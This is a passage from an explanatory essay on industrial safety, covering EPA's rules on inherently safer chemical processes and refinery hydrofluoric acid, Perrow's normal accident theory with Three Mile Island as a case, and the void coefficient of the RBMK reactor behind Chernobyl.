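So a team can compare routes before it can estimate accident frequencies. If it doesn't yet know the fact that would decide between the best two, such as whether an impurity makes the product unusable, it is usually worth developing both until it finds out, even though some work will be duplicated.

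### Why companies stay with what they have

Few engineers would dispute this. EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026), a proposal to amend the agency's rules on chemical accidents, records that in 1995 the agency thought such costly analyses were probably best done while a new process was being designed. Industry commenters said then that companies often did them already. Yet nobody at the Institute plant had systematically asked the questions in all the years it held MIC.

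Money already spent on existing plants explains much of this. Their owners compare the cost of a new process with the cost of keeping the one they have.

Project managers also have little reason to take chances, because they answer for the budget and the opening date, and an unfamiliar process threatens both. Copying the last plant protects their careers, even if it is more dangerous for the neighbours. Kletz's compact distillation machine failed to catch on for this reason, although it was cheaper.

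The benefit is also hard to see. Operators can record an overflow that an alarm stopped, but nobody records the leaks a plant avoided by not having a tank. In most years there is no accident, whether or not a manager has paid to reduce the inventory. Some of the benefit goes to people outside the plant, and the risk to them doesn't appear in the company's accounts unless there is an accident.

Companies have a serious reply, and EPA now accepts much of it. A substitute chemical or a redesigned process can introduce hazards that the review team misses. The best measure against a mechanical failure may be a poor one against sabotage or a flood, so the team can reach contradictory conclusions depending on which cause it considers. EPA argues that owners know their plants and are in the best position to decide.

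The worry about new hazards is fair, but the point about contradictory answers applies much more to safeguards than to inventories. A smaller tank releases less whether corrosion, a flood or a saboteur opens it. And an owner who knows the plant better than any regulator may still give little weight to the risk to people nearby. The argument is a good one against letting a regulator pick the technology, but a weak one against requiring each plant to do its own analysis.

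### Hydrofluoric acid in refineries

The best-known dispute of this kind is over refineries' use of hydrofluoric acid to make alkylate. EPA describes the acid as lethal at 30 parts per million in air. It also accepts that refineries have successfully used potentially safer alternatives, including sulphuric acid, ionic liquids (salts that are liquid at low temperatures) and a solid catalyst. Sulphuric acid burns people on contact, but it evaporates very little, so a spill does not send a poisonous cloud across a town. However, the sulphuric process uses up much more acid than the hydrofluoric process, and somebody has to transport or regenerate it. With any of these catalysts, the unit still contains a large amount of flammable hydrocarbon.

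Refineries have been slow to change. In April 2021 Chevron and Honeywell announced the start-up of the first commercial unit using an ionic liquid. In 2023, 43 American refineries still made alkylate with hydrofluoric acid.

Estimates of the cost of modifying or replacing one of their units run from $50 million to $900 million, and EPA stresses the upper end. The range is wide partly because "modify or replace" covers very different jobs. A rough calculation shows that it matters a great deal which end is closer to the truth.

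Between 2014 and 2023, accidents cost each of these refineries an average of $31.8 million, or about $3.2 million a year. Spread over thirty years at 7 per cent interest, a $50 million change comes to about $4 million a year, and a $900 million change to about $73 million. Even the cheapest change would therefore have cost more than it saved if it had prevented every one of those accidents. It could not have prevented them all, because at least 16 or so did not involve the acid. The refineries had about 61 accidents in the ten years, while all 139 or so American sites with regulated amounts of the acid had only about 45 accidents involving it.

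On the past record, the owners are right. The case for changing depends on an accident that is not in the record. Suppose a large release over a city would do $10 billion of damage and the change would remove any chance of it. (The damage figure is illustrative, and assuming a $50 million modification would remove that chance entirely is generous.) The $50 million change is then worth making if the chance at each refinery is more than about one in 2,500 a year, and the $900 million change if it is more than about one in 140. With 43 refineries, one in 140 would mean a disaster in the country roughly every three years, and there has been none in this period. One in 2,500 would mean one every 58 years or so, which ten years without a disaster cannot rule out. The cheap modification therefore looks easy to defend, unlike the most expensive replacement.

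EPA draws a different lesson from the same accidents. Six of the 43 refineries accounted for 89 per cent of the losses, so it tentatively concludes that most of the others are managing the risk well. It may be right, but chance could produce the same pattern. The six would have lost an average of about $200 million each. If every refinery had the same one-in-seventy chance each year of an accident that size, about six of the 43 would have had one over ten years. Past accidents are some evidence of how well a plant is run, and EPA calls them one of the best predictors of future ones. They are much weaker evidence about the 37 refineries that have not yet had a large accident.

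The agency also observes that sites with hydrofluoric acid have fewer accidents per year than sites with phosgene or hydrogen sulphide. This is true but doesn't address the main objection to the acid, which is how far a release could travel.

### Making companies do the analysis

Rather than leave the matter to owners, New Jersey and Contra Costa County, a refinery district near San Francisco, adopted rules on inherently safer technology long before the federal government did. Their rules ought to provide a natural experiment, but EPA has interpreted the results in three different ways.

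In 2019 the US Environmental Protection Agency compared accident rates and found that places with safer-process programmes did no better than the country as a whole. It concluded that a national rule would probably not work. In 2022, after comments from New Jersey's environment department, the agency withdrew that conclusion because the relevant industries in the state had only zero to two accidents a year. In 2026 it said the data were too limited to judge the programmes by.

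The second and third readings seem right. Suppose New Jersey would have had one accident a year without its programme, and the programme halved that rate. The expected number of accidents over five years would fall from five to 2.5. But even without the programme, there would be two or fewer accidents in about one five-year period out of eight, just by luck. With the programme, there would still be four or more in about one period out of four. Anyone comparing a few years of figures could easily reach the wrong answer in either direction.

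These comparisons also looked only at accidents. A review of safer technology should first change how much hazardous material a plant holds, which inspectors can measure every year without waiting for an accident. EPA's case for or against the rule includes no published comparison of inventories, which would test these programmes better than accident counts do.

Mondaq's *From West, Texas, To Washington, DC* (2026) counts four major rounds of federal rule-making since 2013, when an explosion at a fertiliser depot in West, Texas, killed 15 people. Every administration since Obama's has amended the programme, the Democratic ones tightening it and the Republican ones loosening it.

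| Rule | Who must do the analysis | Who must act on it |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Paper, petroleum and chemical plants with the most closely regulated processes | Nobody |
| 2019 | Nobody | Nobody |
| 2024 | Petroleum and chemical plants with such processes | A group of 662 plants |
| 2026 proposal | New processes of this kind, in any industry | Nobody |

The 2024 rule requires oil and chemical plants in Program 3, the strictest of the three levels in EPA's accident programme, to do this exercise, known as a safer technology and alternatives analysis. Three groups must also assess whether inherently safer options are practicable: plants within a mile of another such plant, refineries that use hydrofluoric acid to make alkylate, and plants that have had a reportable accident since their last hazard review. These groups must also put at least one measure in place after each analysis.

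That measure can be a passive safeguard, or a combination of active and procedural safeguards that reduces the risk at least as much, instead of an inherently safer process. So the rule does not require any refinery to give up hydrofluoric acid. EPA cannot have expected many to do so, because it estimated that all the measures at all 662 plants would cost $1.7 billion over ten years, and changing 43 refineries at $50 million each would cost more than that.

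Industry opposed the rule from the start. According to EPA's *Risk Management Program Safer Communities by Chemical Accident Prevention Final Rule*, a coalition including the American Chemistry Council, the American Petroleum Institute and the US Chamber of Commerce asked the agency in May 2024 to reconsider the rule, and the agency refused that December. Several states and industry groups also challenged the rule in court, as Beveridge & Diamond's *RMP Rulemaking Redux* describes. Earthjustice, an environmental law group that opposes any weakening of the rule, reports in *Trump Administration Moves to Redo Chemical Disasters Safety Protections* that the same three bodies and a dozen others asked the new administration in January 2025 to roll it back, citing costs. In March 2025 EPA announced that it would reconsider the rule.

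These reversals probably discourage investment too. A refinery owner who replaces a unit expects to use the new one for decades. If the duty to consider replacement comes and goes with each election, it makes sense for the owner to wait.

### The 2026 proposal

In February 2026 EPA proposed to drop the analysis, the practicability assessment and the duty to act for all existing plants. A company designing a new Program 3 process, in any industry, would still have to do the analysis. It would consider inherent measures first, then passive, active and procedural ones, and record the result, but it would not have to adopt any of them. This requirement would cover processes that start up three years or more after the rule takes effect, so a plant being designed now might be exempt.

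This places the duty where it costs least to meet, and extends it to industries that the 2024 rule left out. EPA also wants companies to report which safer designs they considered, which they adopted and why they rejected the rest. Nobody has collected this information nationally before. But existing plants hold nearly all of today's hazardous material, and many will run for decades.

The whole proposal would save industry about $235 to $240 million a year, by EPA's estimate. Most of this comes from dropping the three duties on existing plants:

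- carrying out the measures: $169 million a year
- assessing whether they are practicable: $27 million
- the initial analysis: $18.5 million

The new analyses for new processes would cost about $9 million a year.

EPA's main argument is a break-even calculation. Accidents at the 662 plants cost an average of $278 million a year between 2014 and 2023. The measures would have to prevent about 60 per cent of those losses to cover their own cost, or about 75 per cent to cover the cost of the preceding analyses as well. The agency knows of no data suggesting that they would prevent even half.

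Nobody else seems to have such data either, so it is fair to raise the burden of proof. However, like the calculation for refineries, this one counts only a single decade of accidents and leaves out some damage that EPA could not price. A smaller inventory helps most in accidents that are too rare to turn up in ten years. EPA also objects that recent data have not shown the 2024 requirements reducing accidents, but they could hardly have done so, because plants do not have to comply with the safer-technology requirements until 10 May 2027. Most of the 2017 rule never took effect either. The federal duty has no measured effect on accidents or inventories because it has never been in force.

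EPA also notes that reportable accidents fell from 147 in 2014 to 81 in 2023, and that at least 72 per cent of the 662 plants had none in the last five of those years. It correctly adds that most accidents affecting people or property off site happened at plants outside this group. But the group is less than 6 per cent of all registered plants and had 27 per cent of such accidents, about six times the rate of the others. Some of the difference arises because a past accident is one of the criteria that can place a plant in the group. EPA does not dispute that people living near clusters of refineries and chemical plants have had more frequent accidents than people living near other plants of the same kind.

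Sources disagree about whether chemical safety is improving. *Chemical Accidents Rise as Trump Admin Proposes Weakening Safety Rules* (2026), a news digest from the Society of Environmental Journalists, reports that chemical releases that injured or killed people rose by nearly 50 per cent in recent years. Both claims could be true, since the figures measure different things and may cover different years.

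Other objections concern who bears the risk. In the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Trump Administration Weakens Safeguards* (2026), the analyst Darya Minovi argues that the proposal endangers workers, first responders and millions of people who live beside hazardous plants. The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *EPA Proposed to Revise Its Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026) notes that the EPA found, in its 2024 rule, that many of these plants are near low-income communities and communities of colour. The proposal would also remove the map from the public database of plants, so residents would have to search by county or by a plant's name. This would make it harder for them to learn what a nearby plant holds and to question the amount.

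The public submitted about 31,000 comments before the comment period closed in May, according to Spencer Fane's *EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations* (2026). When the law firm wrote this summary in August, EPA was still reviewing the proposal, and the firm expected a final rule late in the year. By the start of December 2026, there was no sign of a final version of the rule, which the Office of Management and Budget lists as RIN 2050-AH37. Until one appears, the 2024 rule remains the law, and the owners of existing plants have to prepare for a duty that EPA has proposed to abolish.

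## Reducing hidden interactions and tight coupling

Once a company has chosen its process, it knows roughly what materials the plant will hold. In detailed design, the engineers decide how the parts connect, which affects how many ways one failure can cause or hide another. Where losing the whole inventory would be a disaster, each connection adds accident scenarios that the engineers must identify to keep the plant safe. In *Normal Accidents*, Perrow tried to explain which systems have too many of these scenarios for anyone to list.

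### Complexity and coupling

In the encyclopedia article *Accidents, Normal*, Perrow again sorts systems by two properties, one of which is how their parts interact. On an assembly line, a breakdown in the middle does not combine unexpectedly with one near the end, so Perrow calls the line linear. A chemical plant may use waste heat from one step to warm an earlier one, which saves fuel but means that trouble in the later step can cause trouble in the earlier one. Perrow calls such systems interactively complex.

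The other property, coupling, is how little slack a system has. In a loosely coupled system, work can wait, the order of steps can change, and people can find substitutes for whatever is missing. A tightly coupled process has to proceed without delay, in one order and by one method, and its only buffers are the ones the designers put in. An electricity grid is tightly coupled. According to IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2018), a disturbance in Atlanta, Georgia, could show up in frequency measurements in Albany, New York.

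Perrow's marks of complexity are mostly things an engineer can look for on a drawing or in a control room.

| | Linear system | Complex system |
|---|---|---|
| Layout | Parts stand apart | Parts stand close together |
| Supplies | Each part has its own | Several parts share one (a common-mode connection) |
| Controls | Each does one job | Each does several, and they affect one another |
| Feedback loops | Few | Many |
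| Information | Operators read it directly | Operators infer it |
| Understanding of the process | Extensive | Limited |

A system can be complex without being tightly coupled, or tightly coupled without being complex. A dam is linear, since its failures are easy to understand, but it is tightly coupled, because nobody can isolate a failure once it starts. A university is complex but loosely coupled, because a dean can replace an absent teacher or reverse a bad decision. Assembly lines are linear and loosely coupled. Perrow classes nuclear reactors and chemical plants as both complex and tightly coupled, and he expects them to sometimes have system accidents, in which small failures combine in a way nobody foresaw and the result spreads before anyone understands it. He calls such accidents "normal" because they come from the way the system is built, even if they are rare.

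### Three Mile Island, 1979

Perrow developed the theory while advising the presidential commission on the accident at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania. On 28 March 1979 the plant's second reactor was running at 97 per cent power. High-pressure water carried heat from the core to the steam generators, where the heat boiled a separate supply of water, the feedwater, into steam that drove the turbine.

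A crew was using air and water to clear a clogged line in the equipment that purifies the feedwater. Water had probably leaked into the air system that operates the equipment's valves, as it had at least twice before. The valves closed, and 36 seconds after 4 a.m. the feedwater pumps stopped.

The plant's automatic systems responded correctly at first. The turbine shut down. The reactor water heated up, its pressure rose, and a relief valve opened to let some of the water out. Eight seconds into the accident, control rods dropped into the core and stopped the chain reaction, though radioactive decay went on producing about 6 per cent of the former heat. Backup feedwater pumps started, but closed valves blocked both of their lines, and may have been shut since a test two days earlier. One of the two warning lights was behind a maintenance tag, and nobody noticed the other. Within two minutes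 the steam generators had boiled dry.

The relief valve should have closed after 13 seconds, but it stuck open for two hours and 22 minutes. In the first 100 minutes, more than a third of the reactor's cooling water escaped through it and the drain system. Two emergency pumps came on after two minutes and began replacing the water at about 1,000 gallons (3,800 litres) a minute. Less than three minutes later, the operators shut one down and cut the other to under 100 gallons a minute. If they had left both running, the accident would have been minor.

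They did this because the water level was rising in the pressuriser, a tank connected to the reactor that is normally part water and part steam. They had been trained never to let the tank fill completely, because the pressure would then be hard to control. According to the NRC, the reactor had no instrument showing whether water covered the core, because its designers had seen no need for one, so the staff judged by the pressuriser level instead. Other readings misled them too.

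| What the operators could read | What it usually meant | What it meant that morning |
|---|---|---|
| No electric power to the relief valve | The valve had closed | The valve had stuck open without power |
| High water level in the pressuriser | The reactor had plenty of water | Steam in the reactor was pushing water into the pressuriser |
| A hot drain pipe below the relief valve | A valve was leaking slightly, as one had been for some time | The reactor was losing its cooling water |
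| Violent shaking of the main coolant pumps | The pumps might break | The pumps were moving steam as well as water |

More than 100 alarms went off within minutes. After about 75 minutes the operators began turning off the shaking pumps, which ended the forced flow of water through the core. The top of the core came out of the water, and its metal cladding reacted with steam to make hydrogen. At 6:22 someone closed a backup valve below the stuck one, which Perrow credits to the insight of a person who had just arrived. More than half of the core melted, although NRC's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* says the small radioactive releases had no detectable effect on anyone's health.

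Perrow counts four failures at Three Mile Island: the loss of feedwater, the blocked backup lines, the stuck valve and the misleading indicator. Three had happened before, and the fourth, the indicator, was a newly installed safety device. He argues that the staff could easily have handled any one of them alone. The blocked lines mattered less than this count suggests. An operator opened them after eight minutes, and investigators found that the delay distracted the crew but otherwise had no significant effect on the outcome.

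An analyst could have foreseen a sticking relief valve and drawn an event tree for it. The next branch would have been whether the emergency pumps started, and they did. The tree would not have shown the connection between the stuck valve and the pumps, which ran through a gauge and the operators' training. The escaping water let steam form, the steam raised the level in the pressuriser, and the high level led the operators to turn off the protection. In the IAEA's terms, the valve was close to a common cause initiator, since its failure both started the accident and disabled the defence. Perrow says the designers had not imagined that steam could mislead the operators in this way.

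### How fast the combinations grow

Analysts might try to catch such connections by checking every combination of failures, but *n* parts form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, and the number of larger sets grows much faster.

| Parts | Pairs | Sets of three | Sets of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 190 | 1,140 | 4,845 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 161,700 | 3,921,225 |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | 166,167,000 | about 41 billion |

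An analyst who spent one minute on each set of four among 100 parts would need about 33 working years. In a plant with 1,000 parts, each out of order one-thousandth of the time, four or more will be out at once about 2 per cent of the time, or a week a year. The analyst therefore cannot safely skip sets of four as too unlikely, even though the chance that four particular parts are out together is one in a trillion.

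Nearly all of those weeks pass without trouble because most parts cannot affect one another. For example, nobody has to study the combination of a broken lamp in the canteen and a worn bearing in a pump. The designer can make more of the plant's parts independent in this way.

Suppose a system has 20 parts, each either working or failed. If any part can affect any other, there are 2^20 = 1,048,576 joint states to consider. If the designer splits the parts into four groups of five that cannot affect one another, each group has 2^5 = 32 states, so the analyst has only 4 × 32 = 128 to consider. The whole system can still be in any of the 1,048,576 joint states, but the analyst can study each group on its own.

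In real systems, the groups usually have to exchange something. If each group passes one yes-or-no signal to the next, the last three groups have 64 cases each instead of 32, and the total is 32 + 3 × 64 = 224. A few connections that everyone knows about therefore add little work for the analyst. If the last group also sends a signal back to the first, the analyst has to follow its effects around the loop, perhaps several times. If the four groups share a power supply that is missing from the drawing, the lists of cases are still short, but they are wrong because they leave out the effects of that supply.

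### Fewer links and more time

The most valuable links to remove are common-mode connections, because one failure there can defeat several protections. At Three Mile Island, water from a cleaning job could get into the air that operated the valves. Keeping the water and air separate would have prevented the first failure in the accident, whether or not anyone had foreseen what followed.

Separating functions also helps when the parts are large. *Safety and accident analysis* (2019) discusses the 1998 accident at the Longford gas works in Australia, where pipes connecting neighbouring plants prolonged the fire. Air traffic controllers divide the sky into sectors that interact only when an aircraft is handed over from one to another. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) argues that air traffic is as safe as it is because people deliberately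 decoupled it. Controllers also keep aircraft well apart so that they have time to correct a mistake.

The time an operator has to respond is easy to calculate in a case like the ammonia tank. If the tank fills at one cubic metre a minute and the high-level alarm sounds when there is room for 3 more cubic metres, the operator has three minutes to stop the pump. If the alarm sounds when there is room for 30, the operator has half an hour. The plant then has to take smaller deliveries, but it also holds less ammonia.

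Other buffers conflict with the aim of keeping inventory small. The methyl isocyanate (MIC) tanks at Institute, West Virginia, were a buffer between units on different schedules, while DuPont's process had almost no slack. DuPont's plant was more tightly coupled in Perrow's terms, yet much safer for its neighbours. Slack matters most where a sudden stop is dangerous, as in a reactor that keeps producing heat after shutdown. Where a stop only loses production, it makes sense to accept tight coupling and avoid storing hazardous material. A designer who needs a buffer should look for a harmless material to store. At Three Mile Island this would have been water, and larger steam generators would have taken longer than two minutes to boil dry.

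Making a system's state visible means measuring what its operators need to know. At Three Mile Island, a light showed whether the relief valve had power, not whether it was open, and a gauge showed the water level in the pressuriser, not in the core. Adding readings can make matters worse, as the 100 alarms did there.

Reducing interactions and coupling can make a system less efficient or more expensive. Perrow writes that Canadian reactors are reportedly more forgiving than the American type but far less efficient. He thinks American companies made a small naval reactor unsafe by scaling it up to save money. But Dulac and colleagues say that simpler, decoupled designs can usually achieve the same basic goals. Neither source gives figures, and the tradeoff surely varies from one system to another.

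Managers cannot easily make up for a design that remains both complex and tightly coupled. Tight coupling requires quick decisions by the few people who can see the whole system, but complexity requires decisions by the operators closest to the equipment, who may be the only ones able to understand a strange combination of small failures. Perrow doubts that an organisation can do both at once and sees no clear solution short of a massive redesign.

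### When a safeguard adds an interaction

Engineers often respond to an unreliable part by adding a second one. Suppose a cooling pump fails to start one time in 100, and a tenth of these failures have a cause that would stop every pump in the room, such as a flood. (The figures are illustrative.) For a set of pumps, the chance that all fail is the shared cause plus the chance that each fails separately:

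- one pump: 0.001 + 0.009 = 0.01
- two pumps: 0.001 + 0.009² = 0.00108
- three pumps: 0.001 + 0.009³ = 0.00100

Adding a second pump makes total failure about nine times less likely, but adding a third reduces the remaining probability by only 7 per cent. If the third pump needs a changeover valve that blocks all three pumps one time in 5,000, the probability of total failure rises to 0.0012, and the plant would have been safer with two pumps.

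At the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan in 1966, according to Dulac and colleagues, a piece of zirconium that engineers had installed as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the flow of coolant. Part of the core melted, and the reactor did not run again until 1970. Perrow, in *Normal Accidents*, also cites Chernobyl, where tests of a new safety system helped cause the meltdown.

Extra safeguards can also make a plant harder to understand. The psychologist James Reason credits defence in depth with making many technologies largely proof against single failures, but he adds that elaborate defences make the system opaque to the people who control it. The political scientist Scott Sagan, who studied accidents with American nuclear weapons, went further and argued that redundancy may do more harm than good.

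That is too strong as a general rule, since the second pump in the example above is plainly worth having. Redundancy helps when the spare is separate from the original and simple to switch to, and the benefit shrinks quickly after the first spare.

### Testing the theory on refineries

Very few people tested Perrow's theory in its first fifteen years (Frederick Wolf, *Operationalizing and testing normal accident theory in petrochemical plants and refineries*, 2001). Wolf made one of the first attempts in a doctoral thesis, which Sammarco describes in *A Normal Accident Theory-Based Complexity Assessment Methodology for Safety-Related Embedded Computer Systems* (2003). He studied 36 petroleum refineries, using their records from 1992 to 1997. He classed refineries with continuous processes as tightly coupled, and those that worked wholly or partly in batches as more loosely coupled. He measured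 complexity by calculating how many states each refinery could be in. At each point where pipes and equipment meet, he counted the possible states of each quantity that staff monitor, such as flow, pressure and temperature, and multiplied all these numbers together.

If each of those three quantities can be low, normal or high, one such point has 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 states, two points have 729, and ten have about 206 trillion. Refineries with high complexity and tight coupling had more accidental releases of hazardous material and more fires and explosions, as Perrow would predict.

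The result is weaker support than it looks, because the index multiplies the states of parts whether or not they can affect each other. It would give the 20 parts in four isolated groups a score of 32 × 32 × 32 × 32 = 1,048,576, the same as 20 parts that all interact. The index therefore measures size at least as much as interaction, and a big refinery has more pipes that can leak. Counting releases is also an imprecise test, since a release from one corroded pipe counts as much as one from an unusual combination of failures. Sammarco adds that the index applies only to refineries.

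*Normal accident theory validated* (Wolf, 2002) found a link between the resources available to 70 American refineries and their accidental releases from 1993 to 1997. If there were no link, chance would produce one that strong about one time in a hundred. Wolf suggests that tight coupling may come from managers' budget decisions as well as from the process. A companion study of 70 refineries over the same years, *Resource Availability, Commitment and Environmental Reliability & Safety*, found the link even after controlling for complexity and coupling. It found no link between releases and capital spending on health, environment and safety. The link with resources fits Perrow's idea of slack, but it also fits the simpler explanation that a refinery short of money puts off maintenance.

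### Can anyone measure complexity?

The trouble with Wolf's index reflects a problem in normal accident theory itself. In *The limits of normal accident theory* (1999), Andrew Hopkins objects that the theory's concepts are ill-defined, that it covers only a very small category of accidents, and that it appears to be wrong in some crucial respects. Sammarco quotes his complaint that there are no criteria for measuring complexity and coupling. Kates said in 1986 that this lack of criteria made Perrow's examples seem anecdotal and subjective.

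Perrow's criteria for complexity and coupling do overlap. He lists limited substitutes as a sign of both, so a plant that depends on one special part counts toward both. Dulac and colleagues define a tightly coupled system as one with many close links between its parts, and conclude that tight coupling leads to complexity. Perrow's definition is based on slack and time, and under it a dam is tightly coupled but has linear interactions. Two careful readers could therefore put the same plant in different corners of his chart.

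In *Operationalizing normal accident theory for safety-related computer systems*, Sammarco (2005) had 32 people operate two versions of a simulated lighting control system, one with more complex requirements than the other. The participants found the complex version harder to predict, observe and use. Of 15 measures of the software's structure, such as the number of separate paths through it, five correlated with these judgements. The experiment measured confusion rather than accidents, but it shows that a designer can compare two versions of a system and choose the less confusing one.

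### Aircraft carriers and nuclear weapons

In the late 1980s another group of researchers, including Karlene Roberts and Todd La Porte, studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control, electricity grids and firefighting teams, which all do dangerous work with few accidents. Their high-reliability theory attributes the low accident rates to training, learning from mistakes, spare capacity and a commitment to safety at every level. If such organisations can manage complex, tightly coupled systems safely, Perrow is wrong to call accidents in those systems inevitable.

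Sagan used the safety of American nuclear weapons, especially during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, to compare the two theories. He called this a tough test for Perrow's theory. He found more dangerous incidents than the high-reliability view could easily explain and concluded, contrary to his expectations, that Perrow's theory had strong support. Still, no weapon went off by accident, which a supporter of the high-reliability view could count in its favour.

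Dulac and colleagues criticise the high-reliability studies on different grounds. They argue that aircraft carriers and air traffic control are neither complex nor tightly coupled. A carrier in peacetime can delay a landing or send the aircraft elsewhere, and the high-reliability researchers themselves wrote that people in these organisations know almost everything technical about their work. Carrier landings also have a higher accident rate than many other risky activities. We can therefore learn little about complex systems from these organisations' good records, which if anything support Perrow.

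This seems right about air traffic control, where the decoupling is easy to see. But without agreed measures, a defender of the theory can call any system with a good record loosely coupled. *Is the Normal Accidents perspective falsifiable?* raises the related problem that a system could still have a normal accident however long it has run without one. Only a comparison of accident rates across many systems could count against the theory, and that comparison needs a measure of complexity that is not just a measure of size.

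### Accidents with simple causes

The most common objection is that most disasters can be explained without Perrow's theory. The danger at Longford was that cold makes steel brittle, which engineers had long known. The investigation found that the company had done hazop studies for some risks there but not for others. Flixborough involved an untested pipe, and at Bhopal safeguards had been switched off.

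Perrow says accidents caused by a component failure are far more common than system accidents, and that Bhopal, Chernobyl, the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* and the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill were not truly system accidents. In each case, designers, managers and workers made large, avoidable mistakes. He blames pressure to produce, investigators who find it convenient to blame operators, and companies that can leave the public to bear the cost.

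Perrow also warns that the causes of an accident look simpler afterwards. Inspectors declared Union Carbide's West Virginia plant very safe shortly before a release there in 1985 sent about 100 people to hospital. They then returned and called the plant an accident waiting to happen. He says that when investigators find conditions A and B after an accident, nobody looks for the plants that had A and B but no accident.

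These replies are reasonable, but they leave the theory with much less to explain. Perrow says that in a pure system accident nobody has done anything seriously wrong. Even Three Mile Island does not clearly qualify, since the company had left a known leak unrepaired and Perrow says its people did not appear to have tried very hard to prevent accidents. The practical conclusion for designers is to fix known problems first. Reducing interactions is still worthwhile, because staff are more likely to notice a simple failure before it becomes complicated if the system has few hidden connections.

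### Abandon, shrink or redesign

Perrow concluded that some systems can do so much damage that society should abandon them, scale them back sharply or redesign them completely, with more linear interactions and looser coupling. Dulac and colleagues call him unnecessarily pessimistic. They argue that his case depends on considering only one safety measure, redundancy, and that most of the better measures, such as removing hazards and decoupling, make a system simpler. Like Hansson, they cite lifeboats as a way to limit harm without foreseeing its cause.

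They are right about redundancy, but wrong to suggest that Perrow offers no other remedy, since redesign is one of his three options. He notes that most dangerous systems have become more linear or more loosely coupled over time, and that nuclear plants might too. Leveson makes a stronger criticism in *Safety-III*. A system can cause harm even when every part works as it should. A reliable gun, for example, is safe in an empty desert but dangerous in a crowded shopping centre. Perrow's definition of a system accident leaves out such cases because it starts from failures.

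People still disagree about how often a redesign is possible at an acceptable price. The space shuttle, an example from Dulac and colleagues themselves, is a hard case. NASA had known for two decades that foam broke off the fuel tank during launch, and every attempt to fix the problem had failed. At any time, more than 3,000 waivers allowed the shuttle to fly with unsolved problems in its 4,000 or so most critical components. Nobody knew how to build a simple shuttle, so NASA had to either fly the complicated one or not fly.

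## Self-limiting responses and the RBMK reactor that lacked them

Removing hidden connections gives a disturbance fewer ways to spread. Designers can sometimes also choose a process that weakens as soon as something disturbs it, much as carbon dioxide limits its own overdose at a waterworks. In most nuclear power reactors, the reaction weakens when the cooling water boils, but in the Soviet RBMK, the type that exploded at Chernobyl, Ukraine, on 26 April 1986, it could strengthen. According to the World Nuclear Association's *Chernobyl Accident 1986*, an industry account, the explosion and fires released at least 5 per cent of the radioactive core. Two workers died that night, and 28 people died of radiation sickness within weeks.

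### Reactivity and delayed neutrons

A reactor produces heat by splitting uranium nuclei with neutrons. Each split, or fission, releases two or three new neutrons, and the power stays constant if on average exactly one of them splits another nucleus. The rest escape or disappear into materials that absorb them, including the control rods that operators move in and out of the core. Engineers write *k* for the average number that cause another fission, and define reactivity as

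ρ = (k − 1) / k

Reactivity is zero at constant power, positive when the power is growing and negative when it is shrinking.

In a graphite reactor like the RBMK, each generation of neutrons follows the last by roughly a thousandth of a second. If all the neutrons appeared immediately and *k* were 1.001, the power would multiply by 1.001^1000, or about 2.7, every second, which is too fast for ordinary control rods to keep up with.

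Reactors are controllable because the fragments of split nuclei release a few neutrons late, after delays ranging from less than a second to more than a minute. The fraction of neutrons that are delayed, β, is about 0.65 per cent in fresh uranium fuel and was about 0.5 per cent in the RBMK's partly used fuel. Unless the reactivity exceeds β, the chain reaction has to wait for these late neutrons before it can grow.

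The time *T* in which the power multiplies by 2.7 is roughly

- below β: T = (β − ρ) / (λρ)
- above β: T = l / (ρ − β)

Here λ is the rate at which the fragments release their neutrons, about 0.08 per second, and *l* is the thousandth of a second between generations. With β at 0.5 per cent, the formulas give these results:

| Reactivity | T | Power doubles about every |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1β | 112 seconds | 78 seconds |
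| 0.5β | 12.5 seconds | 9 seconds |
| 1.5β | 0.4 seconds | 0.3 seconds |
| 2β | 0.2 seconds | 0.14 seconds |

Tripling the reactivity from 0.5β to 1.5β makes the power rise about thirty times faster. At 2β it would grow about 150-fold in the first second. These times are approximate, because the formulas treat all delayed neutrons alike and leave out any effect of the rising power on the reaction, but the rise does speed up sharply at β. A reactor whose control rods take many seconds to act must therefore never reach β.

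### What boiling does to the reaction

The neutrons released when uranium splits move too fast to split more uranium efficiently, so most reactors contain a moderator, a material that slows them down. In most power reactors, ordinary water is both moderator and coolant. If the power rises and some of the water boils, the steam is too thin to slow many neutrons, and the reaction weakens.

In the RBMK, blocks of graphite slow the neutrons, and water runs through tubes in the graphite to carry away the heat. There is so much graphite that the reaction hardly needs the water to slow neutrons, and the water's main effect on them is to absorb some. When the water boils, it absorbs fewer neutrons, which leaves more to split uranium, so the power rises and more water boils.

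Engineers call the steam bubbles voids, and the void coefficient is the change in reactivity for a given change in the share of steam. Temperature affects reactivity at the same time. Hotter fuel absorbs more neutrons, which weakens the reaction almost at once. In the RBMK, hotter graphite strengthened the reaction, but slowly. According to Soviet figures in the IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), a 100 °C rise in fuel temperature reduced reactivity by about 0.24β, and each extra percentage point of steam added about 0.04β. Six more percentage points of steam therefore cancelled the effect of the hotter fuel.

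The power coefficient adds these effects together and gives the change in reactivity for each extra megawatt. In RBMKs with fresh fuel, engineers measured about −0.0004β per megawatt, leaving out the slow effect of the graphite. If a fault adds 0.1β, the power rises until the feedback cancels it, which takes 0.1 / 0.0004 = 250 MW, or about 8 per cent of the reactor's full thermal power of 3,200 MW. The reactor then settles without help. With well-used fuel, the measured figure was +0.00006β per megawatt. Every extra 100 MW added another 0.006β, so the power would have kept rising until something else stopped it.

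### How the void coefficient grew

A new RBMK had more than 200 extra absorbers fixed in its core to offset the high reactivity of the fresh fuel. The staff removed them as the fuel burned. Measurements at three reactors show that the void coefficient then changed sign. The figures give the void effect in units of β, with the number of fixed absorbers in brackets.

| Reactor | Fresh fuel | Used fuel |
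|---|---|---|
| Leningrad 1 | −0.22β (211) | +5.1β (32) |
| Chernobyl 1 | −0.16β (215) | +4.9β (39) |
| Chernobyl 2 | −0.38β (179) | +5.3β (40) |

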